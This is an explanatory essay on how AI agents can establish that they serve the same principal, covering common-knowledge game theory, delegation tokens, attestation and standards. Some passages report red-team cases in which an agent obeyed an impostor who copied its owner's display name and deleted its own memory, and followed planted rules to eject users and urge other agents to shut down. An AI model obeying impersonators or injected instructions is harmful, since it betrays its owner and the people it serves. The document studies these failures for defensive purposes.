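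Weinstein and Yildiz prove that small changes in beliefs at remote levels can decide between rationalizable actions. For any type from a finite list, any of its rationalizable actions and any number of levels k, there is another type that has almost the same beliefs on the first k levels and for which that action is the only rationalizable one. Even perfect knowledge of an agent's first twenty levels of belief might therefore not reveal whether it will share.

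Weinstein and Yildiz adapt the electronic mail game, in which automatic confirmations can get lost. In their example, a joint attack brings each player 0.4, while a player that attacks alone loses 0.6. They compare two versions that differ only in what the players thought possible at the start. In the first, a joint attack might have brought −0.4, so attacking would have been a mistake whatever the other player did. The only rationalizable action is then to stay put, however many confirmations arrive. In the second, a joint attack might have brought 1.2, and attacking would have been best whatever the other player did. The only rationalizable action is then to attack. A player that has received many confirmations has the same beliefs up to a high level in both versions, but should stay put in the first and attack in the second.

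The theorem assumes that each action is, in some possible situation, the best choice regardless of what the others do. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that this assumption is often stronger than necessary. In the file exchange, withholding is the best choice regardless of what the others do when the agents have different principals, but there is no situation in which this is true of sharing. To satisfy the assumption, the designer would have to add one, such as an order to share no matter what.

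Weinstein and Yildiz also describe where their result applies. In both versions of the attack, the alternative payoff had a prior probability of 1/2. If the alternative must be unlikely from the start, as Kajii and Morris require, the version in which everyone attacks is no longer possible, but a version in which nobody attacks still is. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this requirement when there really was an earlier stage with known odds, but they are concerned with agents that simply arrive with beliefs. A company that runs a register and knows its error rate is in the first case and can rely on Monderer and Samet's theorem. Two agents from different makers that meet for the first time are closer to the second.

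Another reply is that people and machines reason only a few levels deep. An agent that stops at the third level cannot react to a doubt at the twentieth. But its choice then depends on its starting assumption, as in the evaluation game, so two agents with perfect credentials may still fail to share.

### Whether coordination needs common knowledge at all

The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that common knowledge is not needed to explain how people coordinate. His doctoral thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, discusses a standard example in which two generals will win only if both attack, and they communicate through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. According to the usual argument, they will never attack, because no number of messages gives them common knowledge. Lederman finds this absurd, and illustrates why by imagining the generals telling their king that they did not attack because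 seventeen messages were not enough.

He first points out that a general needs only to believe that the other will attack. Suppose an angel visits each general separately and truthfully says that the other will attack. Neither knows what the other has heard, but both have good reason to attack. Without an angel, a general can use his sense of how people behave to estimate the probability that the other will attack after a given number of messages. This probability rises towards 1 as the number grows, so the general will eventually be confident enough to attack, whatever the gain and loss, provided both are finite. The thesis also allows for generals who think about each other's reasoning, but only to a limited depth.

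Formal models seem to prove that the generals attack only if they have common belief that both will attack. Lederman traces this result to the models' assumption that, from the start, the generals have common belief that each attacks only if he believes the other will. He drops that assumption and constructs cases in which both attack with any finite number of levels of shared belief, but without common belief.

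The same reasoning applies to A and B. If A has seen colleagues' agents share in 95 of 100 similar exchanges and is certain of B's principal, it has good reason to estimate q at well above 2/3, even without knowing why those agents shared. Common p-belief matters more when A has no such record and has to predict B's choice from B's own reasoning about A. A record may also mislead A if B's maker has since changed how B decides.

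Lederman (2017), in a paper also called *Uncommon Knowledge*, goes further, arguing that people may never have common knowledge, even of what is in plain view. In his example, the hosts of a game show bring out a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with a randomly chosen sailboat, whose mast is 300 cm tall. Two players each win $1,000 if both press a button and the new mast is taller than the toy's. A player who presses alone, or when the mast is too short, pays $100. The mast is obviously tall enough. But if it looks 300 cm tall to one player, for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to the other. If it did, for all she knew it would look 298 cm tall to him, and so on down to 100 cm. The players therefore lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even if both reason perfectly.

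Yet pressing is sensible, and common p-belief can explain why. Since the loss is 100 and the gain 1,000, a player needs a probability of only 1/11 that the mast is tall enough and the other will press. Suppose that everyone who sees more than 200 cm presses, and that the mast is as likely to look slightly taller to the other player as slightly shorter. Then even a player who sees barely more than 200 cm thinks the other has about an even chance of pressing, and so presses too. With a threshold of 2/3, as in the file exchange, that player would not press, and the rule would fail for readings just above 200 cm. A register that returns only "same" or "different" avoids this gradual breakdown because the other agent cannot get a slightly different reading, although A may still doubt that B has read it.

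## Checking whom another agent works for

A register that returns "same" or "different" with a known error rate is a convenient assumption. In practice, A has to infer whom B works for from several kinds of evidence, and most of them show only something narrower, such as which account sent a message or who approved a task.

| Evidence about B | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A claim in a message | somebody wrote the claim | who wrote it, and whether it is true |
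| A display name | what the account's holder chose to be called | whose account it is |
| An account ID | which account sent the message | who or what was using the account |
| A signed credential | the issuer made this statement about B | whether the issuer is right, and whether a thief has B's key |
| A delegation token | a particular user authorised a particular agent, within limits | whether the agent will do what the user wants |
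| A delegation chain | no agent passed on more authority than it had | whether each hand-over served the user |
| Attestation of software | which program is running, and where | what the program will do next |

### Names, accounts and signatures

An agent's unsupported claim about whom it works for is weak evidence, because an impostor can make it as easily as a colleague can. If every agent that contacts A would write "I work for your company", whether or not that were true, then A's posterior probability that the sender is a colleague should equal its prior.

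Display names are easy to copy too, and an agent may notice a copied name in one setting and miss it in another. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred such requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same chat channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused again.

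In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. On the impostor's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings and reassigned administrative access. This single case with one agent doesn't show how often such failures happen. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on this chat platform but not on services that have no stable IDs.

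Even a genuine account ID may not identify an agent. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% have them use shared API keys (passwords for programs). If several agents use the same key, A can tell which organisation holds it but not which agent is using it, or for what.

A signed credential is a statement about B that an issuer, such as the company, has signed with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has changed the statement. But A still has to trust the issuer and obtain the right public key. A's prior also affects how much a valid credential should raise A's estimate.

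Some credentials, such as bearer tokens, work for whoever presents them, so a thief can use a copy. As Otsuka and colleagues explain, a proof-of-possession token works only with a fresh signature over details of the request, such as its address and time. The agent makes this signature with its own key, so a copy of the token is useless without the key.

Under A2A (Agent2Agent), Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its name, skills and login requirements. The operator can sign the card, which ties it to the operator's key, but the signature doesn't show that the contents are true. They are the operator's claims, and no third party has confirmed them.

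### One delegation from the grant to the check

South and colleagues propose a way for a user to give an agent authority that others can verify. They build on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one service use another on a person's behalf, and on OpenID Connect, which adds a way to confirm who that person is. In the file-sharing example, if an employee wants B to exchange a file with A, the design has five steps.

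1. The employee logs in to an OpenID provider, a service that confirms identities. Here the company runs it. The provider signs an ID token with information about her.
2. She registers B with the provider, so that others can look it up there. An agent-ID token gives B a unique identifier and can also list its capabilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that authorises B to act for her. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes (short fingerprints of the data). It also sets out what B may do and when the permission expires.
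4. B presents the tokens to A.
5. A checks that the ID token is valid, that the agent-ID token was properly issued, and that the delegation token refers to both and has the employee's signature. It then checks that the exchange is within the permission and the time limit.

A now knows that someone with an account at the company's provider authorised B to exchange the file. To conclude that B's principal is the company, A must also know that the provider gives accounts only to people who act for the company. If the employee had used a public provider such as Google, the tokens would identify her account but might not show her employer. B has to run the same check on A.

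South and colleagues propose this design but don't measure how well it works. They note that the provider can track which services an agent deals with, because it takes part in the checks. A could accept the delegation token without the full login procedure, but would then have less assurance that the token is current. B could instead carry verifiable credentials, which let it reveal only the necessary facts without always going through one central provider. Renewing and revoking these credentials takes extra work because existing tools for this were built around OpenID providers.

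### When the agent hands the work to another

If B passes the file exchange to a third agent, C, A needs to know whether the employee's permission extends to C. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent restate the permission in exact terms. In their example, a project-management agent forwards a request for financial data to an accounting agent. The accounting agent restates this as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the project-management agent approves.

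The Agent Identity Protocol (Prakash, 2026, *AIP*) puts the limits into the token. Each agent that passes on work adds a signed block, which can narrow the permission but never widen it.

In Prakash's example, a person asks one agent, the orchestrator, to research a topic. The person's system creates a token whose first block permits searching and email, limits spending to 500 cents, allows up to three hand-overs and sets the token to expire after 30 minutes. The system signs this block. The orchestrator then passes the job to a specialist agent at another organisation. To do so, the orchestrator adds a block that identifies the specialist, permits only searching and lowers the spending limit to 100 cents. The block must also include a purpose, here a query about trends in climate policy. The orchestrator signs this block with its own key.

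The specialist presents the token to a search service. The service fetches the public key of the person's system, checks every signature and confirms that the second block grants nothing that the first did not. It also checks the expiry time and the number of hand-overs before it returns results. The specialist can then add a block with a fingerprint of the result and the cost of the work. With a token like this, A could trace C's authority through B to the employee.

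Prakash tested the protocol against six kinds of attack, with 100 attempts at each, and it rejected all 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but not hand-overs beyond the permitted number or hand-overs without a stated purpose. The attempts were repetitions of six scripted attacks on Prakash's own software, so they are little guide to what an inventive attacker could do. In a trial with a real language model, the protocol took about 2.4 milliseconds of a task that lasted 2.7 seconds.

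A valid chain does not rule out abuse. Prakash acknowledges that an agent can use a permitted tool for a harmful purpose, agents in the chain can collude, and a thief with an agent's private key can pose as that agent. The purpose field must not be empty, but the service does not check that the purpose is true. The spending limit applies to each token separately, so an orchestrator with a limit of 500 cents could pass every check and still exceed its limit by giving six agents 100 cents each.

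The protocol relies mainly on short expiry times instead of revocation, so a person who wants to revoke a token may have to wait for it to expire. Two agents with web addresses can check each other, but the first version provides no mutual check for temporary agents whose only identity is a key.

### Attesting the software that is running

A credential check shows A that B's key was used, but another program may have used it. Attestation reduces this risk by inspecting a program before giving it a credential. Otsuka and colleagues describe how this works in SPIRE, a tool that implements SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software. SPIRE checks properties such as the system account the program runs under, the fingerprint of its software package and the cloud machine that hosts it, so a rogue program on the same machine can't get B's credential just by requesting it.

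Two attested programs, A and B, can then set up a connection in which each checks the other's certificate. The check covers only that connection. If B's message reaches A through a gateway, A has authenticated only the gateway, so B needs a separate token to prove that it sent the message.

Rival companies may run identical software, so A still needs a delegation token to learn whom B works for. A also cannot be sure how B will behave, even if it knows B's software. One proposal puts a fingerprint of the model's parameters in the agent's identity record, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. But a language model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and on what it reads during the task, and the same input can produce different outputs. Inferring an agent's aims from its source code is a separate problem.

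### Why a valid credential does not show loyalty

B can pass every check so far and still work against its principal. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a set of rules for its chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added harmful instructions. Ash followed them, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with other agents without being told to. Ash really was its owner's agent throughout, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong.

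In a related failure, which security engineers call the confused deputy, an outsider gets a program to misuse authority it legitimately holds. *Loyal Agents* argues that an agent's training can also leave it poor at guarding its principal's interests.

The model's maker can influence an agent in ways that a delegation token doesn't record. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent, Quinn, that ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When a researcher asked about the imprisonment of a Hong Kong newspaper owner, Quinn's answer broke off with an unknown error. Shapira and colleagues present this as an example of agents reflecting their provider's values, but the error message alone doesn't establish the cause.

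Doubt about B's loyalty lowers A's expected payoff from sharing just as doubt about B's identity does. Suppose B's credential makes A 99% sure that B is a colleague's agent. A also thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody has misled or taken over B, and an 80% chance that B will share if nobody has. Then q is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.71, which is above 2/3, so A should share. If the 0.9 falls to 0.8, q is about 0.63 and A should withhold. A perfect credential would raise q only to 0.64, so the company would then gain more by protecting B from manipulation than by improving its credentials.

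One protection is to limit what a misled agent can do. South and colleagues recommend that ordinary software enforce fixed limits on the files and services an agent can reach. Instructions in plain language can guide the agent within those limits. If B is permitted to access only one file, an outsider who misleads B can obtain at most that file through B.

### What developers tell their models about principals

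Developers also try to train models to recognise whose instructions count. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds an application, then those from the user. By default, instructions inside quoted text or tool output have no authority, and the model should treat them as information.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026), Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and users. A party's role in the conversation determines which kind it is, so another AI agent can be a user. If an agent is not a principal, such as one that negotiates for the other side, Claude should take its messages into account as information but does not have to follow its orders. Claude may also treat the agent with suspicion if it turns out to be hostile.

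*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes information from authority. For example, an agent can use a trusted directory to find the right recipient for a report, but being listed there doesn't authorize the agent to send that person anything more.

Under these rules, A should treat B's claim that they share a principal as evidence to check. If B then tells A to send the file, A should decide whether to send it based on its own principal's instructions. But the rules help only if the model can tell which party wrote a message. Ash, for example, knew that it should take such orders only from Chris but was wrong about who Chris was.

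### When proof of identity makes an agent less careful

An agent may also trust another too much because of a label. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, built 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator could assign work to four sub-agents. One sub-agent had a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, and the other three served the user. In some tasks, the orchestrator saw labels that described each sub-agent's model or identified whether that model belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. These labels could be false. The study covered 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and sub-agents.

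In the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness, the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. The risky response determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels, but in their examples the set of models behind the sub-agents also changes, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

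Contradicting evidence often came too late or had little effect. Across all 16 systems, when another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases on average. In tasks where all four sub-agents had replied, the risk still spread in 13.4% of cases when the correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% when it came after.

Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. The table gives a language model's scores for harm at the end of a task, where higher scores are worse.

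| Condition | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Labels hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Labels proved genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check required before any change | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Proving the labels genuine increased harm in all three harnesses, though only by 0.2 points in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues explain that proof makes a label more credible but doesn't make the sub-agent's advice safer. They favour hiding the labels. This improved 20 of 24 measurements, but final harm still rose slightly in two of the three harnesses.

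The labels in this study concerned models, not principals, so the results are only indirect evidence about A and B. Hiding B's principal would also defeat the purpose of A's check. It is safer for A to use the credential to decide whom it is dealing with, but judge B's requests separately.

### Tracing an agent after the event

When an agent has no credential, or a false one, investigators may still be able to find the account behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for agents that use a vendor-hosted model. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content where the agent will read it. The agent passes the content to its model, so it appears in the vendor's logs. The body then asks the vendor to search its logs from a short period for the content and identify the matching account.

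A unique reference code is enough if the operator is not trying to hide. A hostile operator could rewrite incoming text to remove such codes, so Chocron and colleagues also use combinations of ordinary features, such as a certain tone with a certain topic. They tested this on synthetic conversations, web pages and agents that solved hacking exercises. With five features per session, they got these results:

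| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found when the operator knew the possible features | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

False matches matter because a vendor may serve many customers at once. If 1,000 other conversations are active in the period, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces about 15 false matches alongside the true one. Using nine features and requiring six to match lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about two conversations, but the search then finds only 79% of the marked conversations. The search therefore produces a list of candidates for human review.

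A could not use this method to decide whether to share its file. The search needs an authorised body and the vendor's cooperation, and it identifies the account that paid for the model, which may not belong to the principal. An agent whose model runs entirely on its operator's computers leaves no vendor logs. The prospect of being traced may still deter some impostors.

### Standards in 2026

Existing standards cover the early steps of these checks better than the later ones. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues rated SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work on software identity as ready for use, and noted that the payments company Block had deployed them with OAuth. OAuth handles a single grant from a user to an agent well. The OpenID Foundation also supports tokens that name both the user and the agent. But Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service trace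 a longer chain of agents back to a person.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, had several early proposals for agents. One of them, AIMS, combines software identity with OAuth and links each agent to its owner. It was an individual submission whose security section was still a placeholder. Prakash counts four such drafts from early 2026 and finds that each addresses only part of the problem.

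In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage. According to Otsuka and colleagues, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026. The paper covers governance, protection against malicious instructions, and how to authenticate agents, limit their permissions and keep records that nobody can later deny. It contains no instructions for developers on how to build any of this. In the same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative to develop standards that would let agents from different makers work together.

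Singapore's Cyber Security Agency had already issued more specific guidance in October 2025. The agency asks organisations to keep a register of trusted agents and to authenticate them with short-lived tokens. It also prohibits agents from passing their privileges to other agents without explicit authorisation.

Deployed systems have lagged behind the specifications. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, now supports OAuth, but a 2025 security scan cited by Prakash found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. Zhou and Zhang note that MCP and A2A standardise how to authenticate the two ends of a connection and how to grant broad permissions. Tying a permission to a single action still depends on newer proposals such as Prakash's.

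Two agents inside one company can check each other with existing tools, because the company controls the identity provider and defines the permissions. Different companies have no shared vocabulary for permissions, so even if B's sub-agent presents a complete delegation chain, A may be unable to tell whether a permission written in another company's terms is narrower than the one before it.

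## Making one agent's knowledge common to both

Suppose A's checks have succeeded, so A knows that it and B serve the same company, but B doesn't know this yet. A can send B a notice with the evidence, which B can check for itself. But the notice might get lost, and A would then share its file alone and lose 20. B could confirm that the notice arrived, but computer scientists and economists have found that confirmations help less than one would expect and sometimes do harm.

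### Two generals and a messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray posed the basic difficulty in 1978 as the coordinated attack problem, which Lederman discusses. Two generals who communicate by messenger have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows that the generals cannot attack even if the messenger happens to make every trip safely.

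Their proof removes the messages one at a time. Suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack after a certain number of messages had arrived. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message goes missing. The plan would therefore work without the last message. The same argument removes the message before it, and so on, until the generals attack without receiving any messages. That is impossible because they had no plan at the start.

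A and B face the same limit if their company insists that neither agent ever shares alone. The limit holds even if they don't have to share at the same time. Halpern and Moses prove that no plan can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too.

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* attributes this result to two facts: a joint attack requires common knowledge, and unreliable messages cannot create it. The first holds because, under a plan that never fails, a general attacks only when what he has seen guarantees that both are attacking. So whenever both attack, both know it. If everyone knows about an event whenever it occurs, the event is common knowledge whenever it occurs.

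The second fact holds because when something is common knowledge, each agent knows that it is. So if one agent cannot tell two situations apart, the same thing is common knowledge either in both or in neither. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so its arrival makes no difference to what is common knowledge. Repeating this argument for each earlier message shows that whatever is common knowledge after a hundred messages would also have been common knowledge at that moment without any. Agents that share a clock can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but they get it from the clock rather than from messages.

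### Messages that arrive at an uncertain time

Software usually resends a lost message until it gets through, so delivery may be certain even though its timing is not. Halpern and Moses show that messages still cannot create common knowledge if the delay has no limit. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (Hellerstein, 2026) derives the same impossibility from a general theory of irrevocable choices and adds quantitative bounds.

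A short, known limit on the delay is not enough either. Suppose both agents know that a notice arrives either instantly or after exactly one second, and A's notice doesn't include the time A sent it. One second after sending it, A knows that B has it. B can't tell which delay occurred, so B must wait one second after receiving the notice to be sure that A knows B has it. B may therefore not be sure until two seconds after A sent the notice, so A must wait two seconds to know that B is sure. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second. Common knowledge has infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it, even if the uncertainty is only a millisecond.

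The obstacle is uncertainty about the delay, not its length. If both agents knew that every notice took exactly one hour to arrive, it would become common knowledge that A had sent a notice one hour after A sent it. A shared clock also solves the problem if A writes the time of sending in the notice. Both agents can then work out by when the notice must have arrived, and at that time it becomes common knowledge that A sent it.

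In real systems, there is always some doubt about exactly when a program started or how long a message took. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no new fact ever becomes common knowledge in such systems. They extend the conclusion to people, because listeners don't all understand an announcement at the same instant.

The uncertainty can matter in practice when agents lose by acting alone, even briefly. Morris and Shin (1996) analyse such a case in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, and we can adapt it to A and B. Suppose each agent opens live access to its file, gains 10 a second while both files are open, and loses 20 a second while only its own is open. The notice takes either zero seconds or one second to arrive, with equal probability, and the agents have no shared clock.

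If B plans to open its file y seconds after receiving the notice, then y seconds after sending it, A thinks there is only an even chance that B's file is open. Opening then would lose A an average of 5 a second, so A waits until y + 1 seconds after sending. If A plans to open its file x seconds after sending the notice, then x − 1 seconds after receiving it, B thinks there is only an even chance that A's file is open, so B waits until x seconds after receiving. Both plans can be best replies only if x = y + 1 and y = x, which is impossible. In the only equilibrium, neither agent ever opens its file. Yet if both obeyed an instruction to open as soon as they sent or received the notice, neither file would be open alone for more than a second.

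### Settling for a time window or a deadline

Since agents can't attain exact common knowledge, Halpern and Moses define weaker versions that messages can create. Each supports a correspondingly weaker kind of joint action.

| What the agents know about the channel | What a notice can create | What the agents can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Messages may get lost | none of the versions below | no joint action, even eventually |
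| Messages always arrive, at any time | eventual common knowledge | both act sooner or later |
| Messages always arrive within a fixed window | common knowledge within that window | both act within that window |
| As above, and the clocks nearly agree | timestamped common knowledge | both act at an agreed reading on their own clocks |
| The delay is exact, or the clocks agree perfectly | common knowledge | both act at the same instant |

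Timestamped common knowledge is often the most useful of these for software. Suppose a message takes at most two seconds and the agents' clocks differ by at most one second. At 12:00:00 on its clock, A sends a notice, stating in it that the notice will arrive by 12:00:03 on both clocks. When its own clock shows 12:00:03, each agent knows that the notice has arrived, knows that the other will know this when the other's clock shows 12:00:03, and so on. The clocks may reach 12:00:03 up to a second apart, but this doesn't matter for the file exchange because neither agent sees the other's choice before making its own.

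Agents can also act as if they had common knowledge when they don't. In the example with the one-second delay, A might treat the notice as common knowledge as soon as it is sent, and B once it arrives. A would be wrong for at most a second. Databases allow a similar interval, when one site has recorded a transaction and another has not. Halpern and Moses give conditions under which no agent will ever find evidence against such an assumption. A decision made during the interval can still go wrong, as it would in the live-access example.

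### Why endless acknowledgements stop the exchange

Everything so far about lost messages concerns guarantees, but A doesn't need a guarantee. It should share as long as it thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that B is a colleague and will share too. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that A may not be able to reach that level of confidence even when messages are usually delivered and a great many get through.

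In the file-sharing version of his game, the agents have the same principal with probability 1/2, and only A learns whether they do. A's system sends B a notice only if the principal is the same. B's system automatically acknowledges the notice, A's system acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 5% chance of getting lost. Each agent then sees how many messages its own system has sent and chooses whether to share.

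If B has received nothing, either the agents have different principals, with probability 0.5, or they have the same principal and the notice got lost, with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The probability that A is a colleague is therefore 0.025/0.525, or about 0.05, so B withholds.

Now suppose A has sent the notice and heard nothing back. One explanation is that the notice got lost, which had a probability of 0.05. The other is that the notice arrived but B's acknowledgement got lost, which had a probability of 0.95 × 0.05. The probability that the notice arrived is therefore

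(0.95 × 0.05)/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.95/1.95 ≈ 0.49.

If it didn't arrive, B withholds. Even if B would share after receiving it, A would lose about 5.4 on average by sharing, so A withholds.

B is in the same position after sending one acknowledgement. If B hears nothing more, the probability that its acknowledgement arrived is again about 0.49. If it didn't arrive, A has heard nothing back, so A withholds, as shown above. B therefore withholds too. The same argument applies to every later message, so neither agent ever shares, however many messages arrive.

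When the agents have the same principal, an average of 19 messages arrive before one gets lost. Both agents then know at many levels that they are colleagues, yet they act as if they had never communicated. A more reliable network would not help. If each message is lost with probability e and an agent gets no reply, the probability that its last message arrived is (1 − e)/(2 − e), which is below 1/2 for every e above zero. As the network improves, a lost message becomes less likely, but so does a lost reply, so the two remain about equally likely explanations for silence.

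According to *Faulty Communication*, the result still holds under more realistic assumptions about the timing of messages. It also extends to more than two players who meet in public but never all at once.

### Why a single notice works better

Morris and Shin compare this endless exchange with a simpler procedure, in which the informed side sends one notice and the other side doesn't reply. If the notice again has a 5% chance of being lost, A expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 from sharing, provided B shares on receipt. When the notice arrives, B knows that A is a colleague and will share, so B expects 10. Sharing is therefore an equilibrium, although "never share" is still one too.

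The difference also shows up in common p-belief, which measures how close the agents come to common knowledge. When the notice arrives, B is certain that it did and A assigns a probability of 0.95 to its arrival, so it is common 0.95-belief that they have the same principal. With endless acknowledgements, this is never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or above.

More confirmation does harm because it makes silence evidence that a message was lost. When A sends a single notice and expects no reply, hearing nothing leaves it 0.95 confident that B received the notice. If A expects a reply and none arrives, its confidence falls to 0.49. B knows this, so after replying it must worry about whether A received the reply.

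The harm grows with each confirmation the procedure allows. Suppose the agents agree to stop after a fixed number of messages. The sender of the last message expects no reply and can share with a confidence of 0.95. An agent that misses an earlier message withholds, for the same reason as before. The table gives the best equilibrium result when A and B have the same principal.

| Messages in the procedure | Both share | One agent shares alone |
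|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% (A) |
| 2 | 90% | 4.8% (B) |
| 3 | 86% | 4.5% (A) |
| 10 | 60% | 3.2% (B) |
| endless | never | never |

One acknowledgement mostly moves the risk of sharing alone from A to B, and it makes a successful exchange less likely. Repeating the notice is better. If A sends three copies and their losses are independent, all three get lost once in 8,000 times, and A can expect almost the full 10. But the losses may not be independent, for example if B is offline. The network software can still use acknowledgements to decide when to resend a notice, as long as A doesn't see them before it chooses.

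The unravelling also depends on the stakes. For the less sensitive file, where the loss is 5, A's threshold is 1/3. A could then share after silence and gain 2.3 on average, even with endless acknowledgements, as long as B shares on receiving the notice.

A yes-or-no choice like this one tolerates some noise, but a finely graded choice may not. Morris and Shin consider two people who each choose a point on a long street and want to be as close to each other as possible. Similarly, A and B might each choose how much of a file to reveal, from nothing to everything, with each agent's loss growing as the square of the difference between their amounts. Suppose A knows whether they have the same principal, and B's information about this is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not they do. Each agent's best choice is then the average of the other's two possible amounts, weighted 95 to 5.

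As a result, the gap between what A reveals to a colleague and what it reveals to an outsider must be 0.9 times B's gap, and B's gap must be 0.9 times A's. Only a gap of zero satisfies both, so each agent reveals the same amount whatever it has learned. The agents can avoid this if their designer restricts them to a few settings, such as sharing the whole file or none of it.

### What the practical remedies take for granted

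Messages alone cannot create common knowledge, so every practical remedy relies on something both agents already accept, with each also accepting that the other does.

| Remedy | What must already be common knowledge | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| A shared log or register | both read it up to the relevant entry before choosing | an agent's records show that it chose after reading an older version |
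| Clocks and a deadline | the longest possible delay and the largest clock error | a message arrives late, or the agents act too far apart |
| A trusted intermediary | it sends true notices to both agents or to neither | only one agent has a notice, or the two notices differ |
| A simultaneous announcement | both are listening and will understand it in the same way | one agent cannot restate it when asked |
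| Rules fixed before deployment | both run the same rules and will follow them | an agent withholds when the rules required it to share |

Halpern and Moses observe that if agents have a common memory and their knowledge consists of what is in it, then whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a shared log of this kind for agents that run on language models. Agents can add evidence to the log but cannot change earlier entries, and a standard agreement procedure keeps copies of the log identical. Each agent's beliefs are stored separately, with links to the log entries that support them.

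A log like this gives the agents the same evidence but not necessarily the same beliefs. He and Yu list several ways their beliefs can still diverge. One agent may read an outdated copy of the log, form a belief that no entry supports, or reason differently because it runs on another model. Their design also assumes that the agreement procedure and the links to evidence are trustworthy, and they have tested it only in preliminary simulations.

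If A assigns a probability of 0.95 to B having read the entry, sharing brings 8.5 on average, the same as with a single notice. Adding read receipts can bring back the endless acknowledgements if each agent waits to learn that the other has seen its latest receipt.

**Clocks and deadlines.** With synchronised clocks and a known limit on delays, agents can divide time into rounds and decide together at the end of a round. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) studies how soon they can do this when some agents may crash. In one procedure, FloodSet, every agent starts with a value of 0 or 1 and in each round tells the others which values it has heard of. If up to t of the n agents may crash, all surviving agents can decide on the same value in the same round after t + 1 or n − 1 rounds, whichever is fewer. With ten agents,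 of which at most three may crash, this takes four rounds.

In this model, messages go missing only when their sender crashes. If a working agent's message can also get lost or arrive after the round ends, the guarantee no longer applies. Comparing the recorded send and receipt times would reveal a late message, but only if the clocks are right.

**A trusted intermediary.** In Rubinstein's game, one player has information that the other lacks. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. The players then coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, and the payoffs determine how rarely that must be.

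Suppose an intermediary sends each agent a notice, and each notice has an independent 5% chance of getting lost. An agent that receives its notice is 95% sure the other got one too, which is enough for it to share under the file-sharing payoffs. Both notices arrive about 90% of the time, compared with 95% when A already knows the answer and sends a single notice itself. An intermediary is therefore more useful when neither agent has done the check, or when B wouldn't trust a notice from A. A hacked intermediary could send "same principal" to one agent and "different" to the other. If each notice carries a reference number, the company can later compare what the agents received.

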